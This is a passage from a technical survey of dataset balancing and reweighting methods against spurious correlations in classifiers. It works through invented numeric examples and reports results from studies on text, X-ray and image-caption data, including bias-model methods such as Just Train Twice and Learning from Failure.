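That 0% may reflect a larger shift than the theory covers. The test images appear to be the neutral ones from the first experiment, whose colour depends on the attribute alone. During training, red images had always had label 0, but test images with label 1 and attribute 0 were also red, so this is presumably the group that failed. If so, the rule that produces the colour changed between training and testing. The table also has no unbalanced baseline for the last two graphs, so it cannot show whether balancing helped or hurt there.

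### Why balancing is not deleting an arrow

Schrouff and colleagues show that, for the first graph, balancing is equivalent to deleting the arrows that connect the cue to the label through their common cause, but that this equivalence does not hold in general. In the review task, for example, balancing removes one association and creates another.

In an invented example, two websites each have 400 reviews, half of them well written. Readers on site A vote all of the well-written reviews helpful and half of the poorly written ones. Readers on site B vote half of the well-written reviews helpful and none of the poorly written ones. The spurious attribute is the website, which a model can recognise from some harmless marker in the text.

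| Reviews | Helpful | Not helpful | Total before balancing | Total after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, well written | 200 | 0 | 200 | 133 |
| Site A, poorly written | 100 | 100 | 200 | 267 |
| Site B, well written | 100 | 100 | 200 | 267 |
| Site B, poorly written | 0 | 200 | 200 | 133 |

Helpful reviews on site A and unhelpful ones on site B are too common, so they get a weight of 2/3 and the rest get a weight of 2. The website then no longer predicts the vote. But well-written reviews, which were equally common on both sites before, now make up a third of site A's weighted reviews and two thirds of site B's. Writing quality also looks like a better predictor of the vote than it is, since 83% of well-written reviews are helpful after balancing, while the real figure is 75%.

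Deleting the arrow would make readers on both sites equally generous, and half the reviews on each site would still be well written. Balancing instead selects reviews partly by their votes. An unhelpful review on the generous site must be badly written, and balancing gives these reviews more weight.

In symbols, the balanced distribution of the core feature is

Q(C | Z) = Σ_y P(C | Y = y, Z) P(Y = y).

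When the label Y causes the core features C, P(C | Y, Z) equals P(C | Y) for any attribute Z that affects C only through Y. When the features cause the label, C and Z may be independent overall but become associated once Y is known, so P(C | Y, Z) still depends on Z. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. After balancing, they found no significant association between label and attribute (p = 0.34) but a clear one between core feature and attribute (p < 0.0001), which had been independent before. A training penalty designed for the original causal graph can therefore do harm on the balanced data.

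### A balanced dataset with a group at 0%

Entangled features can defeat balancing even when deployment changes nothing except how often each group occurs. Let Y and Z be independent fair coins, so the data are perfectly balanced from the start. The entangled feature E is OR(Y, Z), which is 0 only when both are 0. The core feature C agrees with Y 60% of the time, whatever the value of Z. Among 1,000 examples, each of the four groups has 250, and a classifier sees these combinations:

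| E | C | Examples with Y = 0 | Examples with Y = 1 | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 300 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 150 | 200 | 1 |

The best classifier predicts E and ignores the core feature. It is right 750 times out of 1,000, and all 250 errors are in the group with Y = 0 and Z = 1, where its accuracy is 0%. A classifier that used only the core feature would be 60% accurate in every group.

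A larger network or more data of the same kind would not help, because no classifier with these inputs can do better on average. The 75% accuracy also depends on the mix of groups. If Z disagreed with Y in 90% of deployment examples, the failing group would make up 45% of the data and accuracy would fall to 55%, below that of the core feature alone.

The failure has an exact threshold. When E is 1, examples with Y = 1 outnumber those with Y = 0 by two to one. Let p be the core feature's accuracy, with p at least one half. If the core feature indicates 0, the odds in favour of Y = 1 become

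2 × (1 − p) / p.

These odds exceed one whenever p is below 2/3, so the best classifier then predicts 1 regardless of the core feature and misclassifies every example with Y = 0 and Z = 1. Above 2/3, the classifier follows the core feature when E is 1. At p = 0.7, overall accuracy is 77.5% and worst-group accuracy is 70%. A small difference in the quality of the core feature can therefore move worst-group accuracy from zero to about two thirds.

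Schrouff and colleagues analyse an example with the same OR rule but no core feature. The best estimate of the probability that Y = 1 is 2/3 when E is 1 and 0 when E is 0. This estimate averages 2/3 among examples with Z = 1 and 1/3 among those with Z = 0, so the predictions depend on Z even though the labels do not.

Puli and colleagues identified the general problem earlier. They call the spurious attribute a nuisance and point out that Y and Z can be independent overall but dependent given X. Knowing Z then helps a classifier interpret the input. In the OR example, a classifier that also received Z would score 80% instead of 75%, because E equals Y whenever Z is 0. Since the attribute is labelled, a practitioner can check for such a gain by training a second model with Z as an extra input.

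Puli and colleagues' remedy is to learn a representation of the input such that, once the representation is known, Z gives no further information about Y. In one of their constructed datasets, the input consists of two noisy numbers, one centred on Y − Z and the other on Y + Z. Each number depends on both Y and Z, but their sum is 2Y plus noise, so Z cancels out. Ordinary training scored 84% on data like the training set and 39% when the relation between Y and Z was reversed. Using the sum alone would score 62% on the reversed data. Their method, which combines balancing weights with a penalty on information about Z, scored 58%.

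They also tried it on chest X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one source and 90% of the healthy images from the other, and the test set reversed this. When they used the X-ray borders as the attribute, accuracy rose from 37% to 61%. The paper does not report results for balancing weights alone, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

### Features that are spurious but necessary

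The discussion so far assumes that an ideal classifier would ignore the cue. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that this is often false for text. They distinguish two kinds of feature:

- An *irrelevant* feature has no effect on the label. Replacing Spielberg's name in a film review leaves the sentiment unchanged.
- A *necessary but not sufficient* feature affects the label in combination with its context. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence about the differential compounding over time. With "not" blanked out, the label is impossible to determine. But plenty of sentences with "not" contradict nothing.

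They define both kinds of feature by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example that has it would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. Irrelevant features score low on both, while negation has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency.

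Joshi and colleagues tested the difference on MultiNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some examples, and their necessary feature was high word overlap between the two sentences. For each feature, they made the labels equally common with and without it, then trained a model on one of the two sets and tested it on both. The model performed similarly on both sets when the feature was "!!". In the word-overlap test, the model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially when one sentence followed from the other.

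They suggest that the two sets require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same thing, while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. The test is harsher than ordinary balancing, which would train on both sets together, but it does show that equal label frequencies do not guarantee equal accuracy.

A balanced model may also keep a feature in its representation because the task requires it. Joshi and colleagues scored how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from the model, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. Balancing reduced the score for the punctuation from 47.6 to 10.2 but left the score for word overlap almost unchanged, at 3.6 compared with 3.5. When they deleted word overlap from the representation instead, accuracy on the hardest group fell sharply.

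The mildness of the cue may not be the only reason balancing brought small gains on MultiNLI in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison. The difficult examples may also require a model to understand negation, which reweighting does not teach.

The benchmark also shows that choosing a causal graph can be hard. Joshi and colleagues treat the words as causes of the label, because changing a word can change the correct answer. Veitch and colleagues treat the label as the cause of the words, because annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the theory's predictions differ depending on the causal direction.

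### Removing a cue can raise the error

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that a cue can be useful even when it adds no information beyond the core features. Suppose the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many linear models fit this example. Khani and Liang choose the one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent also finds in simple settings.

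Without s, that model is 2z₁, which gives z₂ no weight because the training example contains no information about z₂. With s, the smallest weights give z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The true weight on z₂ is 2, so whenever α is between 0 and 4, the spurious feature happens to bring the weight on z₂ closer to its true value, which reduces the error.

Even when the data are balanced, removing the cue can raise the error. Khani and Liang prove that, with at least four core features and fewer examples than features, almost any set of labels and cue values is compatible with both a test set where removing the cue lowers the error and one where it raises the error. Statistics about the cue and the label, including their independence, are therefore not enough to predict whether removal will help.

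The experiments give less reason for concern. In one, a network received a celebrity's photograph and a separate input for whether the person wore earrings, and predicted whether they wore lipstick. Removing the earrings input had these effects:

| Group | Share of data | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
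| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one point on a test set where earrings still predicted lipstick. Accuracy fell in the two groups where the cue agrees with the label, but rose by 26 points in the worst group. Average accuracy also fell by about a point or less in experiments with pairs of digits and with toxic comments. These models had only 500 to 1,000 labelled training examples, and in the digit experiment the difference shrank as the training set grew. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that removing a cue leaves accuracy intact, but the measured drop in average accuracy was small for someone concerned about the worst group.

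### What balancing still gains

Balancing often helps even when it is not theoretically guaranteed to work. Schrouff and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy on the CelebA hair-colour benchmark from 31.4% to 67.4%, although a large gap between groups remained. Joshi and colleagues expect it to help with necessary features, because it gives rare combinations, such as a positive review with a double negation, more influence on training.

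In the OR example, suppose Z agreed with Y in 90% of the original data. When E is 1, examples with Y = 1 would then outnumber those with Y = 0 by ten to one, and the best classifier would ignore the core feature unless its accuracy exceeded 10/11, or about 91%. Balancing lowers that threshold to 67%. Accuracy in the failing group would therefore rise from 0% to 80% if the core feature is right 80% of the time, but would stay at 0% if it is right only 60% of the time.

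Giving the failing group more weight than balancing does can prevent the failure in the 60% case. If that group's weight is doubled, the two labels become equally common when E is 1, and the best classifier follows the core feature there. It then scores 100% in the group where Y and Z are both 0, and 60% in the other three. Its average on balanced data is 70%, five points lower than before, but no group scores lower than it would with the core feature alone.

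This classifier still uses the entangled feature. Veitch and colleagues prove that a method that forces predictions to stay the same whenever Z changes must discard the feature, even when it is useful in every deployment. GroupDRO adjusts its group weights during training, so it can use unequal weights without anyone choosing them in advance. That may be another reason it beat plain reweighting on MultiNLI, where the groups probably differ in difficulty as well as in size.

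## Balancing the data on many cues at once

The methods in the previous section balance the data on one attribute with a few values, but many datasets have a large number of weak cues. In a collection of texts, for example, almost every word is slightly more common with one label than with another. Balancing on all of these cues is difficult because there are too few examples, and it also requires deciding which correlations should be removed.

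### More groups than examples

Twenty binary cues and two labels define 2²¹ groups, or about 2.1 million. A dataset of 100,000 examples leaves at least 95% of these groups empty. If the examples fell into groups uniformly at random, about 97,700 groups would be occupied, nearly all of them by a single example.

Joint balancing then does nothing. Let Z be the whole pattern of 20 cues. If each pattern occurs only once in 100,000 examples, P(Z) and P(Y, Z) are both 1/100,000, so the weight P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y, Z) is P(Y). With equally common labels, every example gets the same weight. Each pattern still identifies its label, and no other weights can change that, because the dataset has no example of the same pattern with the other label.

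Cues in real datasets are correlated, so fewer combinations of them occur, but the groups still shrink quickly as cues are added. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) crosses race, sex, age and country of origin in Adult Income, a standard dataset of 45,222 people. In a stress test that trains on a tenth of the data, each subgroup has about 20 training examples, about five of them with a high income. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) notes that when the same dataset is divided into many groups, some may have no examples of one of the two labels.

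Balancing on each cue separately replaces two million groups with 20 constraints, but it does not control combinations of cues. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) points out that a model can have equal rates for every attribute taken alone and still perform badly on a small group defined by a combination of them.

### What uneven weights cost

A statistical model of the cues can supply weights for groups that are too small to count, but those weights may be very uneven. The usual measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*,

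(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. If 90 examples have weight 1 and 10 have weight 9, the result is 180²/900 = 36, so 100 examples are worth 36. The weights that equalize the four Waterbirds groups reduce 4,795 images to an effective 652.

The cost multiplies with the number of cues. Suppose that k cues are independent of one another within each class, and that each agrees with the label at a rate a. To give all groups the same total weight, an example's weight is multiplied by 0.5/a for every cue that agrees with its label and by 0.5/(1 − a) for every cue that disagrees. The effective sample size is then the number of examples times (4a(1 − a))ᵏ. For 100,000 examples:

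| Number of cues | Each agrees 60% of the time | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96,000 | 84,000 | 64,000 |
| 10 | 66,500 | 17,500 | 1,150 |
| 20 | 44,200 | 3,060 | 13 |
| 100 | 1,690 | Below 1 | Below 1 |

Balancing a hundred weak cues is therefore much harder than balancing one strong cue. Weights that only balance each cue separately can be less extreme, but they do not balance combinations of cues.

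Balancing on just three attributes can noticeably worsen a model's predictions. *FairReweighing* (2025) predicts crime rates in communities and reweights the data on the shares of Black, White and Asian residents. The predictions' unwanted dependence on the Black and White shares fell by 75% to 92%, but R², the share of variance that the model explains, fell from 0.635 to 0.529 or 0.493, depending on how the method estimated the weights. Some of that loss probably comes from removing real information about crime rates rather than from uneven weights.

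### Is every word a spurious cue?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is an artifact, so with two labels, P(label | word) should be one half for every word. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence.

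This is a stricter standard than whether a cue will still predict the label in deployment. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting real film reviews, but object that a model relying on it has learned how reviewers choose words rather than how language expresses an opinion.

They also explain why such correlations are hard to avoid. Suppose an annotator draws examples from an unbiased source, but rejects a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing" and draws again. The share of positive examples among those with the word becomes

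1 / (2 − r).

If r is 10%, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share but makes the bias easier to detect. Under Gardner and colleagues' strict test, which corrects for a vocabulary of 28,000 words, a word with this bias would become a significant artifact after about 8,900 occurrences. Larger datasets therefore tend to have more detectable artifacts. Hiring more annotators helps only to the extent that their habits differ.

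Models do respond to these small biases. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it inputs of just one word. The probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to that label than for the 50 with the weakest. On RTE, a similar but much smaller dataset, the one difference they report was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect within a full sentence could differ.

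### The dilemma of too little and too much balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, start from the same view of single words and argue that it leads to an impossible demand:

1. A word's correlation with a label is spurious because some contexts reverse the word's meaning.
2. The same is true of word pairs and longer phrases. "Very good" is positive, but "not very good" is negative, and sarcasm can reverse a whole passage.
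3. Removing every spurious correlation therefore requires balancing combinations of words as well as single words.
4. If the data are balanced on every combination up to the length of the longest text, each text is equally likely to have any label, and there is nothing left to learn.

Their example of too little balancing is a training set of four texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. But a model can reach perfect training accuracy by memorizing the pairs. It would then misclassify "not very good", which contains a pair it has learned as positive, and would have to guess the label of "good" on its own.

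Balancing the pairs within the same four texts would mean adding a copy of each with the opposite label, and no classifier could then do better than 50% accuracy.

Anyone who accepts Gardner and colleagues' standard will find the first three premises hard to dispute. The fourth is correct, but it applies only when the balanced combinations are as long as the texts. "Very good" can be balanced with a longer negative example, "not very good", whose meaning is still clear. The argument therefore rules out complete balancing but doesn't show that partial balancing is useless. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing removes some cues and can improve generalization. They leave open whether any intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the signal.

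Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. Texts leave much unsaid, so a reader needs default assumptions, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift. Balancing out this association in a dataset keeps the model from learning the default. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they see a reason to prevent a model from having any default.

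Both positions are partly right, as an invented example shows. Of 1,100 reviews that contain the word "good", 820 are positive. To balance the word across positive and negative reviews, each positive review gets a weight of 0.67 and each negative one a weight of 1.96.

| Phrase | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" without "not" | 800 | 100 | 89% positive | 73% positive |
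| "not good" | 20 | 180 | 90% negative | 96% negative |

The word "good" alone no longer predicts the label, as Gardner and colleagues want, but "not good" has become a stronger cue and the default reading of "good" has become weaker. The disagreement is partly about where the model will be used. For more reviews from the same source, 89% is the right probability and 73% is a mistake. For texts in which negation and sarcasm are more common, the weaker default may be safer.

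Schwartz and Stanovsky also cite benchmarks whose creators had filtered out the easy examples, but which larger models soon solved. Accuracy on HellaSWAG, a test of common sense, rose from 47% to 93%. They read this as an arms race in which models find ever subtler cues, but the newer models may instead have become better at the task.

### Reweighting thousands of words

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested the effect of balancing data on single words at a realistic scale. They used three datasets of sentence pairs (SNLI, MNLI and QNLI) and one of question pairs (QQP), where the task is to detect duplicates. In each dataset, they took every word that occurred at least 100 times (3,770 to 6,854 words, depending on the dataset) and searched for example weights that would make all labels equally common among the examples containing that word.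 They used an optimizer to minimize the squared deviations from this target, then multiplied each example's loss by its weight during training.

To test the trained models, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label. They compared accuracy on test examples that had the usual label for such a word with accuracy on examples that had an unusual one. A small p-value means that the model's advantage on the usual labels is unlikely to be chance. The models here are three copies of a pretrained RoBERTa-large for each version of the data:

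| Dataset | Word–label error, before → after | Word-pair error, before → after | p-values, original data | p-values, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 | 10⁻³⁵ to 10⁻²³ | About 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 | 0.006 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| QQP | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 | 10⁻²⁶ to 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁵ |
| MNLI | 0.022 → 0.084 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

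Reweighting removed about 70% of the word–label error, measured as the average absolute deviation in a label's share, in QNLI and QQP but only 30% in SNLI. On MNLI, which had little word bias to begin with, the error nearly quadrupled. Much of the improvement on QQP may come from balancing the two classes, since about 63% of its pairs are not duplicates and that imbalance alone would produce an error of roughly 0.13.

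The models trained on reweighted SNLI and QQP still had a clear bias. The QNLI models did not, but the evidence of bias in them had been weak from the start. Pretraining cannot be the only source of the bias, because smaller networks that Serrano and colleagues trained from scratch were strongly biased on all three datasets, with or without the new weights.

These p-values measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the bias. With a large test set, a small difference in accuracy can produce a tiny p-value, so the results cannot show how much reweighting reduced the bias.

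Serrano and colleagues offer three explanations for the bias that remained. One is a lack of variety. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples. For each of the three labels to get a third of the weight, each of the 13 would have to count on average about 364 times as much as a contradiction. The effective sample size for the word would then be at most 29. A model can memorize those 13 examples without learning anything general about "nobody".

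The unusual examples may also be of lower quality. SNLI's annotators wrote sentences about photographs, which rarely show what someone's favourite thing is, so "favorite" mostly appears in sentences that the photograph neither supports nor contradicts. When a sentence containing "favorite" has another label, that label is more likely to be a mistake. If the test set has the same problem, even a model that ignored the word would be less accurate on these examples.

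The third explanation is that the bias moved into word pairs. In a random sample of 200 pairs per dataset, the average deviation rose on all three datasets and doubled on SNLI, much as "not good" became more predictive in the invented reviews. A model that learns from the pairs could also acquire the word bias. But Serrano and colleagues measured the pairs only in the data, so they did not establish that the pairs misled the models.

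They conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to remove bias from language models. Their evidence comes from short English texts and one reweighting method, which did not fully balance even single words. The study is therefore a better test of what reweighting achieves in practice than of the effect of perfectly balancing words.

### One label for many weak cues

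A single recorded attribute can stand in for many small cues. For example, the hospital that took an X-ray affects the whole image. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that a network could tell one pair of chest X-ray collections from another with 99.6% accuracy from the central 8×8 pixels alone. Nobody could list all the cues involved, but balancing on hospital name needs only four groups.

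Compton and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from one hospital dataset, then added a second. They did this for each ordered pair of four datasets and each of nine diagnostic labels, which gave 108 cases. They tested every network on both hospitals and recorded its worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by hospital and diagnosis.

Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 cases, although it made the training data more like the test data. This is probably because diseases are not equally common at the two hospitals. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in the MIMIC dataset and 1.3% in the NIH dataset, so the source hospital predicts the diagnosis in the combined data. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where this shortcut gives the right answer and fell in the others.

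The researchers then balanced the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital where the disease was rarer, until it was equally common in both:

| Effect of adding the second hospital | Cases | Balancing then helped | Balancing then hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower worst-group accuracy | 47 | 45 | 2 |
| Higher worst-group accuracy | 61 | 35 at most | 26 |

Of the 45 successes, only 33 did better than training on the original hospital alone. In the other 12, leaving out the second hospital would have been better.

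Balancing probably hurt in many of the 26 cases because it discards so many images. Matching NIH's pneumonia rate to MIMIC's means dropping about 81% of the NIH images. When Compton and colleagues held training set size fixed, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of all cases, compared with about a quarter without that control. They did not test reweighting, which keeps all the images.

Removing the shortcut also does not explain all of the gains. Discarding healthy patients makes the disease more common in the training set as a whole, so a network learns to diagnose it more often. That alone could raise accuracy for sick patients, who were probably the worst group in many cases. Worst-group accuracy was low for all the networks, with a median of 16% for pneumonia.

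Balancing the data so that groups have equal disease rates can do harm when the true rates differ. In simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), balancing raised the share of missed cases by 6 percentage points in a small group with a higher true rate of disease, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

### Balancing a billion images

A very large dataset has more examples for each constraint, and a model usually sees each example only a few times, so it has less opportunity to memorize the rare ones. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) balanced a dataset for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and trained each model on a billion image–text pairs. Its algorithm avoids the counting problem by limiting the correlation between each attribute and each label separately. The algorithm penalizes violations instead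 of requiring every constraint to hold. It discarded only about 10% of the data.

One version of the data balanced perceived gender and removed its correlation with occupations. A second version also removed gender's correlation with 42 objects, such as briefcases, tools and computers, which a language model had suggested as possible links between gender and occupation. The reasoning was that a model might still associate pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

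The extra constraints further reduced the models' tendency to associate unrelated images with men rather than women, especially in larger models, but they weakened the reduction in gender–occupation bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the constraints compete when the algorithm cannot satisfy all of them. They also warn that balancing an incomplete list of such objects can increase the dependence on gender, so adding objects to the list does not always reduce bias.

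In a later experiment with a newer architecture and better-filtered data, the version with the extra objects did reduce gender–occupation bias. The researchers showed the model one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. The largest gap between the sexes for any occupation fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on a second and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. Image classification accuracy rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.5%. The model therefore stayed accurate with balancing at this scale, but at least 70% of the measured bias remained on each set.

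Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) used the same technique in *SigLIP 2* on a dataset of 10 billion images. The preference for associating random images with men fell from 35.5% in the previous model to 7.3% in a new one of the same size. They also changed the training objective and the mix of languages, so balancing may not explain the whole drop. When they compared accuracy across household income levels and world regions, the new models had little or no advantage over the old ones.

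## Reweighting with a model of the bias

Balancing on the hospital's name replaces a long list of cues with one label, but someone has to record that label. When nobody has, a bias model can replace it. Some methods upweight the examples that the bias model gets wrong. Others combine its predictions with the main model's during training, so that the main model gains less from learning the cue. Both approaches need a bias model that learns the cue but not the core feature.

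### Upweighting the bias model's errors

*Just Train Twice* trains its first network only briefly, so that it does not fit every example. The examples this network misclassifies form the *error set*, and the second network trains on data that repeats them many times.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group on which ordinary training did worst. These images made up only 19.1% of the set, however. The paper also reports how over-represented each group was, which gives the approximate composition of the whole set:

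| Group | Share of training data | Share of error set | Test accuracy of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 1% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 27% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 19% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 53% | 96.3% |

More than half of the error set therefore consists of cue-aligned images. The researchers think these waterbirds are in the set because waterbirds are the rarer class. Upweighting them helps, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. When the researchers swapped every image in the set for a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The method thus roughly balances groups and classes, and it matters little which images it picks within a group.

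*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains the bias model and the main model at the same time. The bias model's loss on an example is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its cross-entropy gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. The bias model therefore learns mostly from the examples that were easy for it at the start of training.

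The main model then weights each example by

W = L_bias / (L_bias + L_main),

where L_bias and L_main are the two models' ordinary losses on it. If a cue-aligned image has a loss of 0.05 under the bias model and 0.45 under the main model, its weight is 0.1. A cue-conflicting image with losses of 3.6 and 0.4 has a weight of 0.9.

The method assumes that the cue is easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues tested this with coloured digits, in which digit and colour matched in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognize the digit scored 50.3% on test images where the two were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to recognize the colour scored almost 100% with either biased or unbiased training data. Their method worked well when the easier feature was the spurious one, raising accuracy on digits from 35.3% to 63.4% when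 colour matched digit in 99.5% of the training images.

Both methods still need cue labels for tuning, as Idrissi and colleagues found for *Just Train Twice*. *Just Train Twice* reports that choosing settings by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 62.5% for its own method and from 78.0% to 44.1% for *Learning from Failure*. The labelled set can be small, since *Just Train Twice* still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many.

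### Combining predictions during training

A *product of experts* multiplies the probabilities of two models. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use one to keep a model from learning a known cue. One of their tasks is to answer questions about images, where "tennis" is the most common training answer to questions that begin with "What sport". The procedure is:

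1. Train a bias model on the cue alone, in this case the type of question without the image, and freeze it.
2. For each training example, multiply the bias model's probability for each answer by the main model's, and rescale the results to add up to one.
3. Compute the loss on this product, but update only the main model.
4. Discard the bias model after training and use the main model alone.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the main model starts by giving each a probability of 50%. If the bias model gives the correct answer 90%, the normalized product is also 90%, and the gradient on the main model is proportional to the remaining 10%. If the bias model gives the correct answer only 10%, the gradient is proportional to 90%. The gradient is therefore nine times as large for the example where the cue points to the wrong answer.

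Unlike reweighting, the product uses the bias model's probability for every label, not only the correct one. In one test with three labels, Clark and colleagues added a marker that matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one label. Their reweighting baseline weighted each example by one minus the bias model's probability for the correct label. That probability was about 50% for nearly every example, so the weights were almost uniform and the baseline did poorly.

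On the image questions, their approach improved accuracy by 12 points on a test set whose common answers differed from those in the training set, compared with 3 points for earlier work. However, they tuned one variant on the test set itself because they had no other data with a similar shift.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) applies the same product to cues that nobody has named. Its bias model is a weak learner trained on the whole input and expected to pick up the biases by itself. However, the weak learner can also learn part of the core feature. If it predicted the label as well as the input allows, the product would already be as accurate as possible, and the main model would have nothing left to learn.

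### Weak cues and rare cues

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that the usual benchmarks make it too easy for a bias model to isolate the cue. They describe bias by two quantities:

- The *magnitude* of a cue value, such as a water background, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the overall label distribution to the distribution among examples with that value: Σ P(y) log[P(y)/P(y | cue value)]. It is zero when the value does not change the label frequencies.
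- The *prevalence* of bias in a dataset is the share of examples whose cue value has a magnitude above some threshold.

In Waterbirds, the magnitude is 0.43 for land backgrounds and 0.96 for water backgrounds (using natural logarithms). Both exceed a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 1, as in the other benchmarks that Kuang and colleagues criticize. At the same threshold, the prevalence is 0.08 for gender as a cue for skateboards in COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, and 0.15 for race as a cue for risk level in COMPAS, a dataset of scores that a commercial algorithm gave to people convicted of crimes.

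Rare cues normally have low prevalence because their absence is weak evidence about the label. If a share s of the examples has a cue, its absence shifts each label's frequency s/(1 − s) times as far as its presence does, in the opposite direction. In MultiNLI, for example, negation words make a contradiction much more likely, but their absence lowers the share of contradictions only from 33% to about 30%. The magnitude is therefore about 0.4 for the 7% of examples with negation and almost zero for the rest, so the prevalence is 0.07.

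Kuang and colleagues trained models on versions of the coloured digits with different amounts of bias. The table gives average accuracy on a balanced test set, and its last column shows the effect of a fix described below:

| Link between colour and digit in training | Ordinary training | *Learning from Failure* | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| Each of ten colours matches its digit 50% of the time | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
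| One of ten colours matches its digit 98% of the time | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Each of ten colours matches its digit 98% of the time | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |

*Learning from Failure* helped only in the last row, which resembles the usual benchmark. In the other three rows, it lowered accuracy by 22 to 27 points, even when there was no bias to remove. Applying it as a precaution may therefore reduce accuracy substantially.

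The explanation is clearest in the third row, where most images are cue-neutral. A bias model cannot classify these images by colour, so it learns the digits. Its loss on them becomes low, so the formula for W gives them low weights, although they are the best source of information about digits. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and confirmed that the weights of cue-neutral images fell in this version.

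The second row needs a slightly different explanation because every colour there has a magnitude of 0.37. No image is therefore neutral at a threshold of 0.1, even though the paper describes this version as having low prevalence. Half of the images contradict the colour cue, so the bias model probably learns digits from those as well. When the data has no bias, the bias model can learn only digits, and the weights then measure how hard each digit is to read.

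An invented dataset shows the same problem for *Just Train Twice*. Of its 10,000 examples, 700 are cue-aligned, 300 are cue-conflicting and 9,000 are cue-neutral. The bias model misclassifies 150 of the conflicting examples and 900 of the neutral ones, which are simply difficult. The second model then sees each misclassified example 20 times:

| Examples | Number | Total weight after upweighting | Share before | Share after |
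|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflicting | 300 | 3,150 | 3% | 10.5% |
| Cue-aligned | 700 | 700 | 7% | 2.3% |
| Cue-neutral, misclassified | 900 | 18,000 | 9% | 60.1% |
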